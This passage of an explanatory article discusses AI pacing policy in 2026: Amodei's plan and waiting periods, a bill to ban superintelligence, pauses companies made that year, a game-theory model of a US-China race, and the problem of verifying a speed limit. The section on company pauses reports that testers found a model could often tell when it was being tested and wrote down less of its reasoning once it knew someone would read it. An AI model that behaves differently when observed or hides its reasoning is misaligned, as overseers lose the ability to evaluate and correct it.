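| A stolen model runs on unknown servers | almost nothing | almost nothing |

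A shutdown capability may be enough to deal with an attack that someone can see and interrupt, and slowing development may be enough when people only need more time. Both are needed when many untested models are released quickly, because some faults will appear only in use, however long the tests last. Neither measure helps much once a copy of a model has escaped.

Slower progress can also keep a shutdown capability useful. In the earlier invented example, where a $100 billion accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, the capability averts $408 million in expected losses a year. If slower progress halved the chance of an accident, that would fall to $204 million, because there would be fewer accidents to stop. But if unchecked progress made systems so hard to contain that a shutdown worked only 5% of the time, the capability would avert at most about $100 million. Slowing down enough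 to prevent this would make the capability worth about twice as much, even with half as many accidents.

### From the employees' letter to a plan

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the "pacing letter", which the writer Jasmine Sun, speaking in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, dated to the end of July 2026. In September, Amodei linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed a three-step plan.

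1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training as well as afterwards. The Indian Express reported that they would have desks, badges and company laptops.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to make such an agreement, so this step needs government support.
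3. *Coordination with rivals.* The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China. They would start with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment, but he did not ask them to stop training models. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. The Indian Express reports that he thought a wider lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later.

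The sequel, published on 30 November, turned the plan into principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, itemises what he wanted the law to require:

- a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release,
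- tests by a government agency or a licensed organisation, with a government power to block training, internal use or release,
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company,
- a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model may help to build later ones, and
- safety and security requirements that rise with a model's capability, under an agency that can block models that fall short.

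The power to block internal use resembles a shutdown order, but officials could use it before anything had gone wrong. A model that has not started running also cannot resist. However, officials would have to judge the danger from tests alone.

### What a waiting period limits

Amodei compared the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. If each model must wait *w* days before it helps build its successor, this step can happen at most 365/*w* times a year, or 26 times for a 14-day wait, six for 60 days and four for 90. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, exempts safety research from it, and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

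The 14-day wait delays research only slightly while models improve gradually, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.8 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Fourteen days with the old model then produce as much as 12.6 days with the new one, so the company loses 1.4 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the company would lose about 11.5 days. The rule therefore slows research most after a sudden leap, when people most need time to study the new model.

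Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, which has to stop rather than slow down a little. He optimistically assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. A 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Amodei's own reasoning therefore supports the longer, legally required waits far better than the voluntary ones.

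Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers even those waits too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he objected that progress could still accelerate dramatically under every one of Amodei's proposals. Elon Musk, who had endorsed the September essay, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test.

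### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop some AI development rather than slow it. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. It would also halt development of certain advanced models until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

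Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes a bill under which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would authorise and inspect advanced models. The department could also order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative, so the bill includes a shutdown power. Some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee when Amodei published his sequel.

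Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using the existing ones. A halt in development would therefore disrupt a hospital less than a shutdown of the model it already uses would, though the hospital would have to wait for any better model.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, gave the strongest reason to prefer a halt. They argued that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose in future, so a regulator who judges models one by one could approve unsafe ones. A halt makes those judgements unnecessary while it lasts, but the permanent ban requires them again, because somebody has to decide which systems count as superintelligent. The bill's definition includes systems able to plan and carry out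 actions that could destroy humanity, and no one can safely test that ability in full.

Amodei's case against a pause mixes two objections. One is that a pause is infeasible because China would carry on, and the other is that it is undesirable because AI will cure diseases and companies can build it safely. A binding agreement with China would remove only the first objection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, because the answer would show how much of his disagreement with Sanders is about China.

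### What companies stopped in 2026

| What stopped | How long | What ended it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of Claude Mythos Preview | from April; the public got a comparable model on 9 June | Anthropic's decision | whether the public had access |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days in June | the government lifted its order | everything, from any customer's account |
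| OpenAI's largest planned training run | a few weeks, until 28 August | OpenAI's decision, after security work and more tests | very little |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | at least six weeks, from November to January | still delayed in early December | little, except from inside |
| General release of new Anthropic frontier models | no fixed end | Anthropic is waiting until it can detect misuse better | whether new models appear |

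The June suspension was the only case in which models in general use were shut down, and the only one in which the decision to restart rested with someone outside the company. In *AI #173*, thezvi called it a pause in the deployment of frontier capabilities. The suspension was not pacing in Amodei's sense, because Anthropic's research could continue.

OpenAI's pause was expensive, and Rodriguez gives the company credit for it. In the extra tests, the testers found that the new model, GPT-6 Astra, could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone would read it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway. A pause with no agreed condition for ending it gives a company more time but doesn't settle what the company must learn before it continues.

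Rodriguez also found a reason to doubt that any company will stay paused while its competitors continue. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Anthropic's delay concerns *pretraining*, the early stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another hostile account, reports that Amodei said the delay was for work on alignment and on protecting the model's weights, and that no incident had caused it. He promised to extend the delay if the work was unfinished in January. A six-week delay is not trivial, because rivals' systems would become about 1.3 times as capable in that time if capability doubled every four months.

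Critics replied that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. Outsiders could not tell the difference, since they would see no new model in either case. Anthropic had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus in late October, before the essay. The prospectus is better evidence of the delay than a blog post because investors can sue if it is false, but it does not establish the motive. On 9 November Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the latter only to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research told CNBC.

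Embedded evaluators could tell a deliberate delay from a late project if they could read the company's plans and messages. thezvi writes that the companies have not granted the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. A column in The New Indian Express says that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, whereas an AI company invites its own evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they report. Amodei's proposed law would partly fix this, since the evaluators could come from the government or need a government licence.

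### A race between two states

Governments face the same problem as companies, because each may fear that a rival will use its pause to get ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, examine when a state would pause out of self-interest. Their model has two states that want superintelligence and four parameters:

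- the *capability gap*, which is how far the leader is ahead,
- the *winner's advantage* (*W*), from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything,
- the *cost of catastrophe* (*C*), measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1, and
- *technological uncertainty* (σ), which makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead.

Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states. A state that pauses still develops AI, but as safely as possible, and may still win, though more slowly. A "pause" here is therefore closer to a strict slowdown than to a ban.

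If a state expects its rival to pause, it should pause as well when

*C* > (*W*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) × *q* − 1

where *r* is the risk from racing and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If it expects the rival to race, it should pause only when

*C* > ((1 − *r*) × *W*/*r*) × (e^(*r*/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1

For two equal states, with *W* at 1, σ at 0.1 and *r* at 0.15, a state will match a rival's pause only if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It will pause while the rival races only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. The model produces four outcomes, which the paper calls worlds. The examples below use the same values.

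| World | Leader's chance of winning | Cost of catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 50% | 1 | both race, though both would do better if both paused |
| Trust | 50% | 2 | each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races |
| Safe Harmony | 50% | 10 | both pause |
| Subversion | 90% | 2 | the leader pauses and the laggard races |

In the Trust example, each state's expected payoff is 0.5 if both pause and 0.125 if both race. Neither gains by breaking a mutual pause, but a state that pauses alone expects −0.06, so reliable evidence that the other has paused would be enough to keep both paused. Such evidence would not be enough in the Preemption example, because each state does better by racing whether or not the other pauses.

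In September, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", which corresponds to *W* = 1 in the model. If *W* were 0.7, the lower threshold for equal rivals would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and the Preemption example would become an example of Trust. Governments could therefore make a pause easier to agree on by promising to share the benefits of AI, even if nobody changed their mind about the danger.

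A column in The New Indian Express interprets Amodei's essay as a plan for Subversion, in which the United States slows down and uses export controls to keep China from overtaking it. The column objects that a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support this, but export controls can still change who wins. If controls raised the leader's chance from 90% to 99% in the Subversion example, the laggard would still race, but its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 4%.

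It is hard to judge whether China fears catastrophe enough to pause. Hot Air reports that the Chinese government's safety framework warns of AI accelerating its own improvement. But a foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's call by condemning "fearmongering". And 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese universities and laboratories published a road map towards self-improving AI two days before the September essay.

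The 15% risk is the paper's estimate from surveys of experts. At a 5% risk, the lower threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9, so anyone who thinks the danger is smaller has much less reason to pause. The model also assumes a single round, only two states, and a catastrophe that would be equally bad for both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, also assumes equal harm, although real governments may disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be more than about anything else. The preprint with the 15% estimate has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's model is most useful for showing what a pause would depend on, but it doesn't establish which of the four worlds the United States and China are in.

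### Counting missiles and measuring a rate

Amodei's model for an international speed limit is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missile launchers, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The test-ban treaty of 1963 also covered only what other countries could detect from a distance. It prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

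A rate is harder to check than a number, even with full access. An inspector has to measure capability at two dates, on a scale that both sides accept, and include models that nobody outside the company has seen. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and could conclude only that its progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. If a treaty had set the limit at 1.5, they could not have told whether Anthropic was breaking it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control of AI and thinks this would require a cap on the rate of progress, but does not know a good way to set one.

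Negotiators can instead limit something easier to observe, such as chips, which inspectors can count. But a company that doubled the efficiency of its algorithms could get twice as much out of the same chips, and Amodei concedes that companies could game limits on inputs. He prefers to block models based on their capabilities, but this depends on tests that a model like Astra may recognise. A waiting period is simpler to verify, because an inspector only has to check a company's records for whether it used a certain model before a certain date. The inspector would still need to enter the building, and Hot Air doubts that any Chinese company would admit one from the West.

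### Rivals, newcomers and customers

David Sacks argues that companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and that liability for damage already gives them a reason to be careful. He has also said that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Sacks is right that a company can delay its own model, as Anthropic did, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. Liability also works only if the company can pay and the victims survive to sue. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

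Another complaint is that pacing would protect the companies that are already ahead. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Nvidia, Meta and SpaceXAI telephoned Trump in August and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules. It also questions the independence of METR, which gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that foundation, works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

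How much the rules would burden newcomers depends on whom they cover. Hot Air cites a draft bill from Anthropic that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 calculations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. That threshold alone would cover many smaller developers. The framework Anthropic published in June was narrower. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it exempted any developer with no more than $500 million in AI revenue and no more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. Those rules would exempt a start-up but might cover a well-funded challenger trying to catch up, and a rule that delays every new model by the same 90 days tends to keep the current leaders ahead.

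The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears of fake news and spam that now look exaggerated. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence with each new warning. But the evidence in 2026 includes real break-ins, which nobody could have cited in 2019.

Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with much of the November essay but distrusts its source. According to Common Dreams, which quotes his public post about the essay, he said the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei says passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the strong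 bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
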